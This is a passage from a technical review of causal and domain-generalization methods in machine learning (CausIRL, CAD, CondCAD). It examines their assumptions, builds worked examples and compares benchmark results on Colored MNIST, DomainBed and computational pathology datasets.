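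The penalty can help when data are limited, because equal support alone can then be almost useless. Suppose 30% of the patches in B have values of Z that occur in only 0.01% of the patches in A. The supports are equal, but a random sample of 5,000 patches from A has a 61% chance of containing none of these values. A classifier trained on such a sample is unconstrained on 30% of the patches in B, just as if the supports differed. Making the distributions of Z in A and B more similar would reduce this risk. The penalty therefore addresses a problem that the theorem's assumptions exclude, but it can discard useful information if $\lambda$ is too large.

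The theorem's conditions also differ from those of domain generalization. The theorem requires equal support in every domain, including the target, but a penalty computed on training domains can only bring those domains closer together. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder needs information about the target and use this to justify oracle selection in their main benchmark experiments. But choosing among ten hyperparameter settings by target accuracy provides far less information than training the encoder on target data.

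### In what sense the method is causal

Ruan and colleagues neither draw a causal graph nor define an intervention. Their central assumption, covariate shift, is probabilistic, and several causal graphs can satisfy it. It holds if the input causes the label and the domain directly affects only the input, $D\to X\to Y$. It also holds in some anti-causal tasks. If a disease causes symptoms and patients choose a clinic according to their symptoms, the graph is $Y\to X\to D$, and the disease is independent of the clinic given the symptoms, as covariate shift requires.

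In the tumour-slide graph, covariate shift is less certain. The image is a collider between stain and tissue, so the hospital can provide information about the label even when the image is known. For example, if a pale area could be due to either the tissue or the stain, knowing how strongly the hospital stains its slides helps to tell which. Covariate shift holds if the image is clear enough that knowing the hospital would not change the label probabilities.

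The covariate shift assumption fails in Colored MNIST with logarithmic loss, because the same combination of shape and colour has different label probabilities in the two training domains. Theorem 1 therefore does not cover one of the best-known examples of a spurious feature. It applies to errors at values of Z that are absent from the source, not to errors that arise when the relationship between a feature and the label changes.

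A causal graph can still guide the choice between the penalties, since CAD aims at $Z\perp D$ and CondCAD at $Z\perp D\mid Y$. Ruan and colleagues give a practical reason for CondCAD. They expect it to be easier to optimize because the encoder does not have to remove the information that the domain and the label share.

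## Experiments with shifts built by the experimenters

CausIRL and CAD are derived from assumptions that nobody can fully check on data from real hospitals. Experimenters who build a shift themselves decide what differs between the domains, so they can make these assumptions true. They can often also calculate the best accuracy that any method could reach, which is a stricter standard than ERM's accuracy. If a method fails on data that satisfy its assumptions, the cause must be the penalty, its estimate from small batches or the training procedure. Success shows that the method can exploit the structure it assumes, but is no evidence that hospital or camera data have that structure.

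### Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar links to the label

Constructed shifts differ in what they change, and a method that copes with one kind may fail on another. Federici, Tomioka and Forré, in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, measure a shift by how much an example reveals about whether it comes from the training or the test distribution. If T records which of the two it comes from, the shift splits into two parts:

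$$I[X,Y;T]=I[X;T]+I[Y;T\mid X].$$

The first part is covariate shift and the second is concept shift. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training images and 10% of the test images. If colour is the only input, the covariate shift is zero because both colours are equally common in training and test. The concept shift is about 0.32 nats if training and test are weighted equally.

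A predictor's excess loss is its loss beyond that of predicting the true label probabilities given its input. Federici and colleagues prove that, when the training and test domains are weighted equally, any predictor's excess losses in the two domains sum to at least twice the concept shift. When the input is colour, this minimum is 0.64 nats. A predictor that exactly reproduces the training link between colour and label does much worse, with no excess loss in training but 1.40 nats in test.

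*OoD-Bench* (Ye and colleagues, 2022) divides shifts differently, by how the features that do not cause the label change. Diversity shift comes from feature values that occur in the training data or the test data but not both, such as pencil strokes when no training image is a sketch. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but are related to the label differently in each, such as colour in Colored MNIST. Ye and colleagues found that methods that did well on one kind of shift had limitations on the other. CAD's theorem addresses diversity shift, and IRM's condition targets correlation shift.

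### CausIRL on data that follow its graph

Chevalley and colleagues generated data from structural equations that match their assumed graph:

$$Y:=N_Y,\quad D:=N_D,\quad G_1:=Y+N_1,\quad G_2:=2Y+2D+N_2,\quad G_3:=D+N_3.$$

Y and D are independent coin flips with values 0 and 1, and the other noise terms are independent normal variables with variance 1. In the tumour slide example, $G_1$ is the shape of the nuclei, $G_2$ their darkness and $G_3$ the background tint. The encoder receives all three factors directly, so it does not have to extract them from an image.

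The experiment used 1,000 examples, 200 of them for testing. The encoder had one hidden layer and produced a five-dimensional representation Z, which CausIRL penalized with MMD. Chevalley and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained two linear classifiers on Z, one to predict the label and one to predict the domain. They repeated this three times for each of six values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 10.

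A larger $\lambda$ made the domain harder to predict, as intended. At $\lambda=10$, the domain classifier's accuracy was 50%, the same as chance, but the label classifier's was only 54.2%. That is also hard to distinguish from guessing, because accuracy on 200 examples has a standard error of about 3.5 points and the reported value is the best test accuracy reached during training.

Chevalley and colleagues say this fall is expected because "Y and D are strongly correlated". But their equations make Y and D independent, and in 1,000 draws the sample correlation of two independent coin flips usually lies within 0.06 of zero. Invariance could still plausibly reduce performance somewhat, since $G_2$ depends on both variables. A short calculation shows how large that reduction needs to be.

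The tint can correct the darkness for the domain:

$$G_2-2G_3=2Y+N_2-2N_3.$$

D has dropped out, at the price of extra noise. Adding this difference to $G_1$ with a weight of 0.4, the ratio of its signal to its noise variance, gives

$$G_1+0.4\,(G_2-2G_3)=1.8\,Y+N_1+0.4\,N_2-0.8\,N_3.$$

The noise has variance $1+0.16+0.64=1.8$. The two class means are therefore $1.8/\sqrt{1.8}\approx1.34$ standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them classifies $\Phi(0.67)\approx74.9\%$ of cases correctly, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The table compares this predictor with three others.

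| Predictor | Depends on D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $G_1$ | no | 69.1% |
| $G_1+(G_2-2G_3)$ | no | 73.0% |
| $G_1+0.4\,(G_2-2G_3)$ | no | 74.9% |
| $G_1+1.1\,G_2-0.4\,G_3$ | yes | about 81% |

Exact invariance thus requires a loss of about 6 points relative to the last predictor, whereas the trained encoder lost about 27. The graph does not make the fall to 54.2% unavoidable, since even an encoder that simply dropped both style variables would have kept 69%.

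The way MMD is estimated may explain part of the gap. Chevalley and colleagues' formula includes each example's similarity to itself, so the estimate stays above zero even when both samples come from the same distribution. With 32 examples in each pool and an average similarity of 0.5 between different examples, the expected estimate is $(1/32+1/32)\cdot0.5\approx0.03$, which adds 0.31 to the loss at $\lambda=10$. The domain-free predictor reduces the prediction loss by only about 0.18, from 0.69 to 0.51. A constant representation avoids the added penalty, so training may produce one even though the true MMD is zero for both the constant and the domain-free representation. The encoder could also reduce the penalty by shrinking Z, so collapse is likely but not inevitable.

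The experiment therefore confirms that the penalty removes information about the domain. However, a constant representation also contains no information about the domain, and at the strongest penalty setting the encoder learned a nearly constant one.

### CAD with and without the target domain

In CAD's theory, an encoder's quality is measured by the performance of the worst classifier that fits the source perfectly. Ruan and colleagues constructed an approximation of this setting from real images in the PACS dataset. They treated the dataset as the entire population, with no separate test images, and trained the encoder on labelled images from all four domains.

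To find a bad classifier, they added wrongly labelled target images to the source data and trained on both. If the encoder gives photographs and sketches of dogs the same values of Z, the classifier cannot mislabel the photographs without also mislabelling the sketches, but if their values lie in separate regions, it can label every sketch correctly and every photograph wrongly. The score therefore indicates how badly a classifier using that encoder can do on the target while still fitting the source.

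Adding either the CAD penalty or the entropy penalty significantly improved this worst-case score compared with training the encoder without a penalty. As $\lambda$ rose, performance on the target improved until about $\lambda=100$, where performance on the source began to fall. On ordinary benchmarks, Ruan and colleagues used values of at most 1. With separate test images and a classifier trained in the usual way, the penalties raised accuracy only from 95.9% to 96.7%, although the encoder was still trained on labelled images from every domain.

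Excluding the target domain from the encoder's training had a much larger effect. When the encoder had access to all four domains, the worst-case classifier's average log-likelihood for the correct label was −0.8. When Ruan and colleagues trained the encoder on three domains and tested on the fourth, the average fell to −4.2. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 45% and 1.5% for the correct class. Giving each of the seven classes the same probability would score −1.95, so a classifier using the second encoder could do far worse than uniform guessing. This fits the theory's claim that no guarantee is possible without knowledge of the target. Ordinary training would not necessarily find such a classifier, because the procedure deliberately trained it on wrong labels.

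Ruan and colleagues also compared five ways to choose the partner whose identity the encoder learns to predict:

- an image of the same class from any domain;
- an image of the same class from one fixed domain;
- an image of the same class from the input's own domain;
- an altered copy of the input, for instance with changed colours;
- a mixture that picks from any domain 10% of the time and from the input's own domain otherwise.

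The first two choices are domain-agnostic, as the theory requires, and they worked well. Altered copies and partners from the input's own domain did far worse. The mixture also did very well, which suggests that a modest share of partners from other domains is enough to connect the domains. This would matter for web data, where most captions might mention a drawing style but some do not. The practical difference is smaller than this measure implies, since average accuracy on PACS differed by only half a point between partners from any domain and partners from the same domain.

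### Colored MNIST and the rule that chooses lambda

Colored MNIST, unlike these two tests, was designed around a feature whose link to the label reverses. The task is to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Besides the two training domains described earlier, the dataset has a third in which colour agrees with the label in only 10% of images. Shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy in all three domains.

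Chevalley and colleagues tested CausIRL on this dataset with DomainBed, the testbed of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which holds out each domain in turn for testing and averages the three accuracies. The table shows the results in per cent. The baselines differ slightly from the 2020 values given earlier, but the pattern is the same.

| Method | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
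| ERM | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| CORAL | 51.5 | 39.7 | 58.6 |
| CausIRL with CORAL | 51.7 | 39.1 | 58.4 |
| MMD | 51.5 | 36.8 | 63.3 |
| CausIRL with MMD | 51.6 | 36.9 | 63.7 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 40.7 | 57.0 |
| CDANN | 51.7 | 39.1 | 59.5 |
| V-REx | 51.8 | 36.9 | 67.0 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 40.3 | 67.7 |

With training-domain selection, 15 of the 16 methods in the full comparison score between 51.4% and 52.1%, and ARM, a meta-learning method, scores 56.2%. The averages are near 50% because they combine accuracy well above chance on two test domains with accuracy far below chance on the third. When the test domain is one of the first two, the training data contain one domain where colour agrees with the label and one where it disagrees. Colour is then almost useless in the pooled data, and ERM learns shape. When the reversed domain is the test domain, colour predicts 85% of the training labels, so the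 best training predictor follows colour and scores 10% on the test domain. The ideal values for ERM are therefore 75%, 75% and 10%, with an average of 53.3%.

Most of the differences under oracle selection should therefore come from the reversed domain. If every method scores about 73% in each of the other two domains, the averages imply scores in the reversed domain of about 27% for ERM, 45% for CausIRL with MMD and 57% for IRM. On this estimate, only IRM of the three clearly beats the 50% expected from random guessing, and CausIRL with MMD may have beaten ERM by weakening the influence of colour, without making good use of shape.

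CausIRL's random mixtures made no visible difference. With MMD, CausIRL scored 63.7% (standard error 0.8 points) and the pairwise version 63.3% (1.3 points). The two versions also performed about equally with CORAL. Similar scores are expected if CausIRL mainly rescales $\lambda$, since oracle selection can compensate for the scale. Leave-one-domain-out selection works no better for choosing $\lambda$ in CausIRL than in pairwise penalties, because when only one training domain is left, CausIRL's penalty measures only sampling noise.

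CDANN's result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the method is designed to enforce a suitable condition here but beats ERM by less than two points, even with oracle selection.

### The same digits with different graphs

Federici and colleagues separated the choice of condition from the quality of its implementation. They built three versions of Colored MNIST. The first keeps the original structure. In the second, the domain also affects which digits occur, and in the third, it affects how common each label is. The last two versions correspond to the earlier examples of hospitals that differ in their mix of tissue and in how common the disease is.

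Federici and colleagues compared four criteria: the marginal, class-conditional and invariant-prediction conditions, and the information bottleneck, which limits the total information in Z and ignores domains. Colour and digit together contain everything in the image that matters for the label, so there are only 20 relevant combinations, and the mutual information in each criterion can be computed exactly. The researchers could therefore optimize the criteria directly before testing the neural networks that approximate them.

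They also divided the test error into the information about the label that the encoder loses, $I_{\text{test}}[X;Y\mid Z]$, and the error of the trained classifier given what Z retains. This distinguishes an encoder that discards only colour from one that discards everything. With stable class proportions, a constant representation has no classifier error but loses all the information about the label.

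The table shows which conditions reduced the test error while retaining useful information about the image.

| What the domain affects besides the link between colour and label | Marginal | Class-conditional | Invariant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | yes | yes |
| Which digits occur | no | no | yes |
| How common each label is | no | yes | no |

The last two rows agree with the graphs discussed earlier. In the first row, the marginal condition fails because both colour and shape satisfy it.

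On the second dataset, enforcing either alignment condition worked no better than the information bottleneck, which discards information without regard to domains. A penalty that enforces the wrong condition can therefore look useful when compared only with ERM, simply because it weakens the model's reliance on all features, including colour.

The neural networks did not always match the results of optimizing their criteria directly. On the original dataset, most came close. On the second, IRM was based on the right condition but ended far from the optimum, which Federici and colleagues attribute to the approximations in its practical objective. On the third, CDANN was also based on the right condition but had difficulty meeting it because adversarial training was unstable. The team raised $\lambda$ slowly after an initial phase of nearly plain training and plotted the results for the whole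 range of values. The curves show the results reached as $\lambda$ increased, but a user with only training data would still have to choose a value.

Veitch and colleagues ran a related comparison on product reviews and found that the penalty helped when it matched the direction of causation in the data. Kaur and colleagues changed several attributes at once, such as the colour and rotation of digits, each with a different relation to the label. Existing methods lost more accuracy under these combined shifts than under single ones. Accuracy in new domains was highest with the correct independence conditions and lower with incorrect ones. Together with the results on the three datasets of digits, these experiments are good evidence that the causal graph matters for the choice of penalty, at least when the experimenter knows it.

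### Failures under a suitable condition

The slab dataset of Mahajan and colleagues shows that a suitable condition may not be enough even when the class proportions and the stable feature are the same in all training domains. Each input has two coordinates. One has a simple linear relation to the label, but noise affects it in no examples in the first training domain, 10% in the second and all in the test domain. The other has a stable relation to the label but is harder to learn, because the classes alternate in blocks, or slabs, along its axis.

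| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6 | 6.6 |
| DANN | 53.0 | 1.4 |
| CDANN | 55.9 | 2.5 |
| MMD | 62.9 | 5.0 |
| Class-conditional MMD | 58.9 | 3.4 |
| CORAL | 63.1 | 5.9 |
| Class-conditional CORAL | 64.7 | 4.7 |
| Random same-class pairs | 59.5 | 3.5 |
| Pairs with the same slab value | 77.8 | 6.0 |

CORAL and MMD did somewhat better than ERM, but the two adversarial methods did worse. Every method except the last reached about 100% and 95–96% in the two training domains, so the simple feature explained nearly all the training labels. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that the network learns this feature first and keeps it, because an encoder can shift the feature's values until the distributions within each class match. The penalty then changes how Z represents the spurious feature without removing it.

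Pairing inputs with the same slab value raised accuracy to 77.8%. A user would have to know the stable feature already to form these pairs, so the result shows what the right comparison could achieve rather than what to expect in practice. As with the rotated digits above, knowing which examples to compare mattered more than the choice of distance.

Alignment can fail even with access to the test inputs. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, used images of the digits 0 and 1. In the single training domain, they shifted zeros about five pixels left and ones about five pixels right, with a standard deviation of one pixel. In one test domain the digits were not shifted, and in another they were shifted randomly, regardless of which digit was shown.

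Plain training scored 42.9% on the unshifted digits. DANN and three other adaptation methods, which also received unlabelled test images, scored between 40.4% and 41.9%. Liu and colleagues argue that adaptation strengthened the misleading representation of position. Matching the distributions of Z cannot prevent this, because the labels come only from training images in which position and digit are correlated.

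The paper's own method, CSG, fits a causal generative model. It assumes that a semantic factor and a variation factor together produce the image, that only the semantic factor causes the label, and that the association between the two factors can change between domains. On the unshifted digits, CSG reached 81.4% accuracy without using any test images. A version that treats the two factors as independent when it predicts reached 82.6%, and one that used unlabelled test images reached 97.6%. With random shifts, the three versions reached 61.7%, 62.3% and 72.0%, in that order, compared with 47.8% for plain training.

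These gains are much larger than those from any alignment penalty in the same test, and Liu and colleagues selected the models on training-domain data. But position separates the two digits almost perfectly in training, so training on the labels does very little to favour shape over position. The success must therefore depend largely on how the model divides an image into two factors, and that division might not favour shape in a more complex task.

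### Recent tests with an unknown graph

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses constructed shifts to test whether a method can choose the condition itself. Behnam and Wang trained on the two usual Colored MNIST domains, with 5,000 images from each, and tested only on the domain where the correlation between color and label is reversed.

| Method | Condition | Accuracy in the reversed domain (%) |
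|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 27.2 |
| IRM | invariant prediction | 21.3 |
| V-REx | equal risks | 24.3 |
| CIRCE | class-conditional | 10.3 |
| SaCRL | chosen from data | 45.2 |

CIRCE enforces the class-conditional condition, which Behnam and Wang consider correct for this dataset, but it still scored almost exactly what a classifier using only colour would score. They say its fixed penalty did not overcome the colour shortcut within the training budget shared by all methods. SaCRL had the highest accuracy, 45.2%, which is below chance for two classes. Its 18-point advantage over ERM may therefore reflect weaker reliance on colour, and does not show that it learned to recognize digits. The standard deviation over five runs was also large, at 10 points for SaCRL and 11 for ERM.

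SaCRL was better at identifying graphs than these accuracies suggest. In the earlier simulations from published causal networks, it was right more often when the data violated the main competing condition more clearly. It was right in 95% of runs when the violation was 56 standard deviations above the level expected by chance, and in 75% when the violation was 4 standard deviations above it.

Behnam and Wang also built data in which input and label influence each other, a case that none of the three graphs describes. When the two directions were equally strong, SaCRL gave almost equal weight to two of its conditions and reached 73.9%, compared with 61.2% for ERM, 61.3% for IRM and 66.5% for CIRCE. When the training domains were much more alike, SaCRL fell to 57.2% and ERM to 50.2%. An approximate condition can therefore help even when no exact one exists, but it helps less when the training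 domains provide less information about what changes. However, Behnam and Wang used oracle selection for the penalty weight. ERM has no such weight, so part of SaCRL's lead over it may come from information about the test domain.

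## Comparisons on standard image benchmarks

The causal graph behind an ordinary collection of photographs and drawings is unknown, so a standard benchmark cannot confirm a method's theory the way a constructed shift can. It can still show whether a penalty raises accuracy on tasks that were not designed to suit it, provided that the baseline without the penalty is trained just as carefully.

### What DomainBed holds equal

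Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because earlier papers had compared methods using different networks and tuning, and sometimes had not stated how they selected models. It covers seven datasets, whose sizes Chevalley and colleagues list as follows.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | link between colour and class | 3 | 2 | 70,000 |
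| Rotated MNIST | angle of the digit | 6 | 10 | 70,000 |
| VLCS | collection the photograph comes from | 4 | 5 | 10,729 |
| PACS | photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch | 4 | 7 | 9,991 |
| Office-Home | artwork, clip art, product picture or photograph | 4 | 65 | 15,588 |
| Terra Incognita | place where a wildlife camera stands | 4 | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 6 | 345 | 586,575 |

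Each domain serves as the test domain in turn. For every algorithm, including ERM, and every test domain, DomainBed draws 20 random hyperparameter settings, trains a model with each, and applies the three selection rules to the same 20 models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new settings, new initial weights and new data splits, so their standard errors include variation from the search as well as from training. Except on the digits, they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and applied random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images. The first study, in 2020, took 45,900 training runs.

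With training-domain selection, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets. The best of the other eight methods, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, and the worst averaged 65.5%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. On four datasets, ERM also beat the best previously published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz listed, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They attribute this to the larger network, the augmentation and the tuning, and add that competing methods might gain from the same techniques. In the 2021 conference version, they claim only that ERM leads on average across datasets, and they list a competitor with 87.8% on PACS.

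### CausIRL on the seven datasets

Chevalley and colleagues added their two methods to DomainBed in 2022. The first three columns of results below give their averages over seven datasets, in per cent, and the last two leave out DomainNet.

| Method | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle | Training-domain, six datasets | Oracle, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausIRL with CORAL | 67.3 | 64.9 | 69.4 | 71.5 | 73.9 |
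| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| CausIRL with MMD | 66.2 | 64.1 | 69.2 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Adding CausIRL to CORAL makes almost no difference to accuracy. Adding it to MMD raises average accuracy by 2.9 points under training-domain selection, but most of that gain comes from DomainNet, where MMD scored 23.4% alone and 40.3% with CausIRL. On the other six datasets the average gain is half a point, and ERM scores higher than MMD with or without CausIRL. This smaller gain disappears under oracle selection.

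Plain MMD's score on DomainNet has a standard error of 9.5 points, compared with less than one point for most methods. The mean and standard error over three repeats would fit two results of about 33% to 35% and one below 5%. Oracle selection still gives only 23.5%. The oracle would have picked any of the 20 settings in the bad repeat that worked for a given test domain, so the whole repeat probably failed. In the 2020 study, pairwise MMD had reached 39.4% on DomainNet with a standard error of 0.8. Using that figure in the later table would raise MMD's average to 65.6% and leave CausIRL 0.6 points ahead.

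It is less clear why CausIRL avoided the failure. With five training domains, its expected penalty is only a little over a tenth of the pairwise penalty at the same $\lambda$, as calculated earlier, and a weaker penalty is less likely to destabilize training. The code may also contribute, because the published code for CausIRL with MMD replaces an undefined penalty with zero. The short pairwise code printed beside it does not, although the full baseline may. Under either explanation, the large gain would come from more stable training and have little to do with the causal argument.

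Chevalley and colleagues probably took their baseline results from earlier DomainBed experiments instead of rerunning them, which makes differences of a few tenths of a point harder to interpret. Testing one algorithm under all three of DomainBed's model-selection rules takes 5,280 training runs (88 ways of leaving out one or two domains × 20 hyperparameter settings × 3 repeats). Chevalley and colleagues report 10,560 runs, exactly enough for their own two methods.

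Some differences are still larger than the noise. If the errors on the seven datasets are independent, the average has a standard error of about 0.3 points for ERM and 0.2 for CORAL, with or without CausIRL. CORAL's lead of 0.9 points over ERM is then almost three times the standard error of the difference. CausIRL with CORAL trails CORAL by 0.2 points, less than one standard error. But three repeats give only a rough estimate of the noise, and CORAL led ERM by only 0.2 points in the 2020 study.

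Under training-domain selection, almost every method scores about 98% on Rotated MNIST and 52% on Colored MNIST, so these two datasets hardly separate the methods. On the other five, which contain natural images, CORAL averages 64.6%, CausIRL with CORAL 64.2%, ERM 63.3% and CausIRL with MMD 62.8%. The gap between CORAL and ERM is therefore somewhat larger on natural images than in the average over all seven datasets. It is largest on Office-Home, where CORAL scores 68.7% and ERM 66.5%.

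Under oracle selection, CausIRL with MMD leads ERM by an average of half a point across all seven datasets, but this lead depends on Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, CausIRL with MMD averages 70.1% and ERM 70.5%, while CausIRL with CORAL still leads ERM by 0.7 points.

Chevalley and colleagues consider leave-one-domain-out selection closer to their assumptions, because it selects settings that work in an unfamiliar domain. Under that rule, CausIRL with CORAL beats ERM by 1.7 points, and half of that gain comes from Terra Incognita, where ERM falls to 41.4%. Yet ERM with training-domain selection averages 66.6%, more than any method in their comparison achieves with leave-one-domain-out selection, so a user who can choose the rule would lose accuracy by choosing the one that favours CausIRL.

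### Thirty algorithms on tissue images

An evaluation by researchers other than a method's inventors removes one source of bias, since inventors usually know best how to tune their own method. Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, compared 30 algorithms, including CausIRL, CAD, CondCAD, CORAL and MMD. They extended DomainBed and used three tasks:

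- CAMELYON17, the tumour patches from five hospitals in the running example, with equal class proportions everywhere;
- MIDOG22, in which the model must tell dividing cells from lookalikes in five tumour types from humans and dogs, and in which class proportions, scanners and labelling habits all vary;
- HISTOPANTUM, their own new dataset of tumour and normal tissue from four kinds of cancer, with differing class proportions.

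Zamanitajeddin and colleagues held out each domain in turn, used ResNet-50 and selected models on training-domain data. They repeated everything on random subsamples containing 1% of CAMELYON17, 30% of MIDOG22 and 3% of HISTOPANTUM. The study took 7,560 runs. For each test domain, they tried only three random hyperparameter settings per algorithm, compared with 20 in DomainBed, and trained each setting three times, so they describe the results as initial findings from an out-of-the-box application.

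The table gives F1 scores in per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged patches that are positive) and recall (the share of positive patches that the model flags). SSL is ERM starting from a network pretrained by self-supervised learning on 19 million tissue patches, and stain augmentation is ERM trained on patches with randomly altered stains.

| Method | CAMELYON17 | MIDOG22 | HISTOPANTUM | HISTOPANTUM, 3% sample | Average, full data | Average, subsamples |
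|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL | 95.2 | 76.1 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| Stain augmentation | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 86.5 | 82.7 |
| CausIRL with CORAL | 92.8 | 74.9 | 87.1 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 80.6 |
| CondCAD | 93.3 | 74.6 | 82.7 | 86.6 | 83.6 | 80.5 |
| CausIRL with MMD | 94.2 | 72.9 | 81.8 | 86.3 | 83.0 | 76.4 |
| CORAL | 95.9 | 74.9 | 78.0 | 85.9 | 82.9 | 79.7 |
| ERM | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 87.3 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
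| CAD | 93.4 | 73.5 | 80.2 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 80.1 |
| MMD | 94.3 | 69.0 | 78.8 | 86.6 | 80.7 | 72.7 |

On the full data, CausIRL with CORAL ranks fourth of 30, CondCAD tenth, CausIRL with MMD fourteenth, CORAL fifteenth, ERM seventeenth, CAD nineteenth and MMD twenty-eighth. On the subsamples, ERM rises to eighth, ahead of every alignment and contrastive penalty in the table, while CausIRL with CORAL falls to eighteenth and CondCAD to twenty-first.

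CausIRL with CORAL ranks well on the full data because of one dataset. It scores 9.5 points above ERM on HISTOPANTUM, about the same as ERM on MIDOG22, and 2.6 points below it on CAMELYON17. On HISTOPANTUM, ERM scores 87.3 when trained on 3% of the patches, almost ten points more than when trained on all of them, so CausIRL with CORAL trained on the full data only matches ERM trained on the small sample.

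A likely reason is overtraining. The runs lasted about 30 epochs (passes through the data), so a model trained on the full data received over 30 times as many updates as one trained on the sample. The full-data model may have adapted too closely to its three training cancers. Training-domain selection would not reveal this, since the held-out patches come from the same cancers. If this is right, CausIRL protected the model against overtraining, and a shorter run might have done the same for ERM.

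The reported errors are small enough to take some of these differences seriously. On HISTOPANTUM, they are 0.2 points for CausIRL with CORAL and 0.9 for ERM, and on CAMELYON17 they are at most 0.6. MMD is much less stable. On the MIDOG22 subsample, its F1 is 43.0 ± 14.4, compared with 59.2 ± 7.7 for CausIRL with MMD and 72.6 ± 0.5 for ERM. As on DomainNet, CausIRL improves on a version of MMD that sometimes fails, but here it scores below ERM.

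The study also allows a modest check of the theory about class proportions, which implies that CondCAD should outperform CAD where the proportions differ between domains. CondCAD scores the same as CAD on CAMELYON17, where the proportions do not differ, but 1.1 points higher on MIDOG22 and 2.5 points higher on HISTOPANTUM. These results fit the theory, although the 2.5-point gap is smaller than its uncertainty of about three points. However, the theory does not explain why CausIRL with CORAL performs strongly on HISTOPANTUM, since that method aligns marginal distributions even though the proportions differ.

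The same group's earlier survey, *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023), also ranked stain augmentation first, in a comparison of 28 algorithms on MIDOG22 alone. The next two methods scored 75.7 and 75.2 in both studies. The studies probably share these runs, so they should not count as two separate confirmations.

### Augmentation, weight averaging and larger networks

Stain augmentation separates an image into its stain components, randomly changes their strength and recombines them. This simulates a technician re-staining the slide, and Zamanitajeddin and colleagues suggest viewing it as a causal approach. Like a causal graph, it relies on someone knowing that stain varies between hospitals and does not change the diagnosis. It applies that knowledge to the input image, where a mistake is visible, and needs no domain labels. Its average F1 was 3.9 points higher than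 ERM's on the full data and 0.8 points higher on the subsamples. Much of the larger gain comes from HISTOPANTUM, so the doubt about overtraining applies here too. On CAMELYON17, stain augmentation improved on ERM by 0.7 points with all the data and by 2.6 points with 1% of it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as feature removal, because each random change to the training images makes the model less sensitive to what was changed. Their version of ERM already includes colour changes and occasional conversion to grayscale. To improve on ERM, a penalty tested in DomainBed therefore has to remove something these augmentations leave behind, which may be one reason the gains are so small.

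Weight averaging requires no knowledge of the domains. SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) stores the network's weights at every step during a late stretch of training and predicts with their average $\bar\theta=\frac1T\sum_t\theta_t$. Validation loss on the training domains determines where the stretch begins and ends. The aim is to find a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Suppose that near the best weight $\theta^*$ the loss rises as $\frac h2(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, and that in a new domain the best weight lies 0.5 away. Moving to the new domain then raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature $h$ is 4, but only by 0.05 if $h$ is 0.4. This argument relies on the assumption that a new domain shifts the loss surface without changing its shape, which may not be true when a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses.

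HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita*, a leaderboard of published results, contains one comparison in which weight averaging appears to be the only difference. GMDG, a method that combines several training objectives, scores 60.7% on Terra Incognita with a large network called RegNetY-16GF, and 65% when SWAD is added. The network seems to matter even more. ERM with ResNet-50 reached 46.1% in the table of Chevalley and colleagues, and 53.0% with oracle selection. GMDG's 60.7% is 14.6 points above the lower of these scores, which is more than twice the largest gain over ERM that any penalty achieved on Terra Incognita in their results (6.5 points). However, GMDG also has its own objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the network's effect, and the leaderboard gives no selection rule. The top entry, at 69.6%, combines CORAL with a newer network and another method, UniDG,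 so it does not show how much CORAL contributes.

Larger networks usually come with more pretraining, which changes what the test measures. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) presents evidence that supervised ImageNet weights leak information about the test domain, most clearly when that domain resembles ImageNet. The PACS results in the 2020 study are consistent with this. ERM scored 97.8% when photographs were the test domain, but 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons, though photographs may also be easier. Web-scale training sets may already contain the test domains, as Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025).

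Pathology researchers now also study the choice of pretrained network itself. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* compares ten large models pretrained on tissue images. On test data from new centres and scanners, the models still recognized well whether a slide contained tumour, but they were clearly less accurate at sorting patches into several tissue types, and some lost much more accuracy than others. The study did not add any domain generalization technique to these models, so it did not test whether a penalty would reduce the remaining loss of accuracy.

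### Do the claimed gains use the same rules?

A gain of one or two points means little if the new method and the baseline used different selection rules. In Chevalley and colleagues' table, switching from training-domain to oracle selection raises ERM's score by 2.1 points on average, by 1.2 on PACS and by 6.9 on Terra Incognita. A method no better than ERM could therefore appear to gain two points if its oracle result were compared with ERM's training-domain result.

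This caution applies to Contrastive ACE, SaCRL's results on PACS and CAD's main benchmark results, all of which relied on oracle selection. Comparing them with ERM is fair only if ERM's settings were chosen in the same way.

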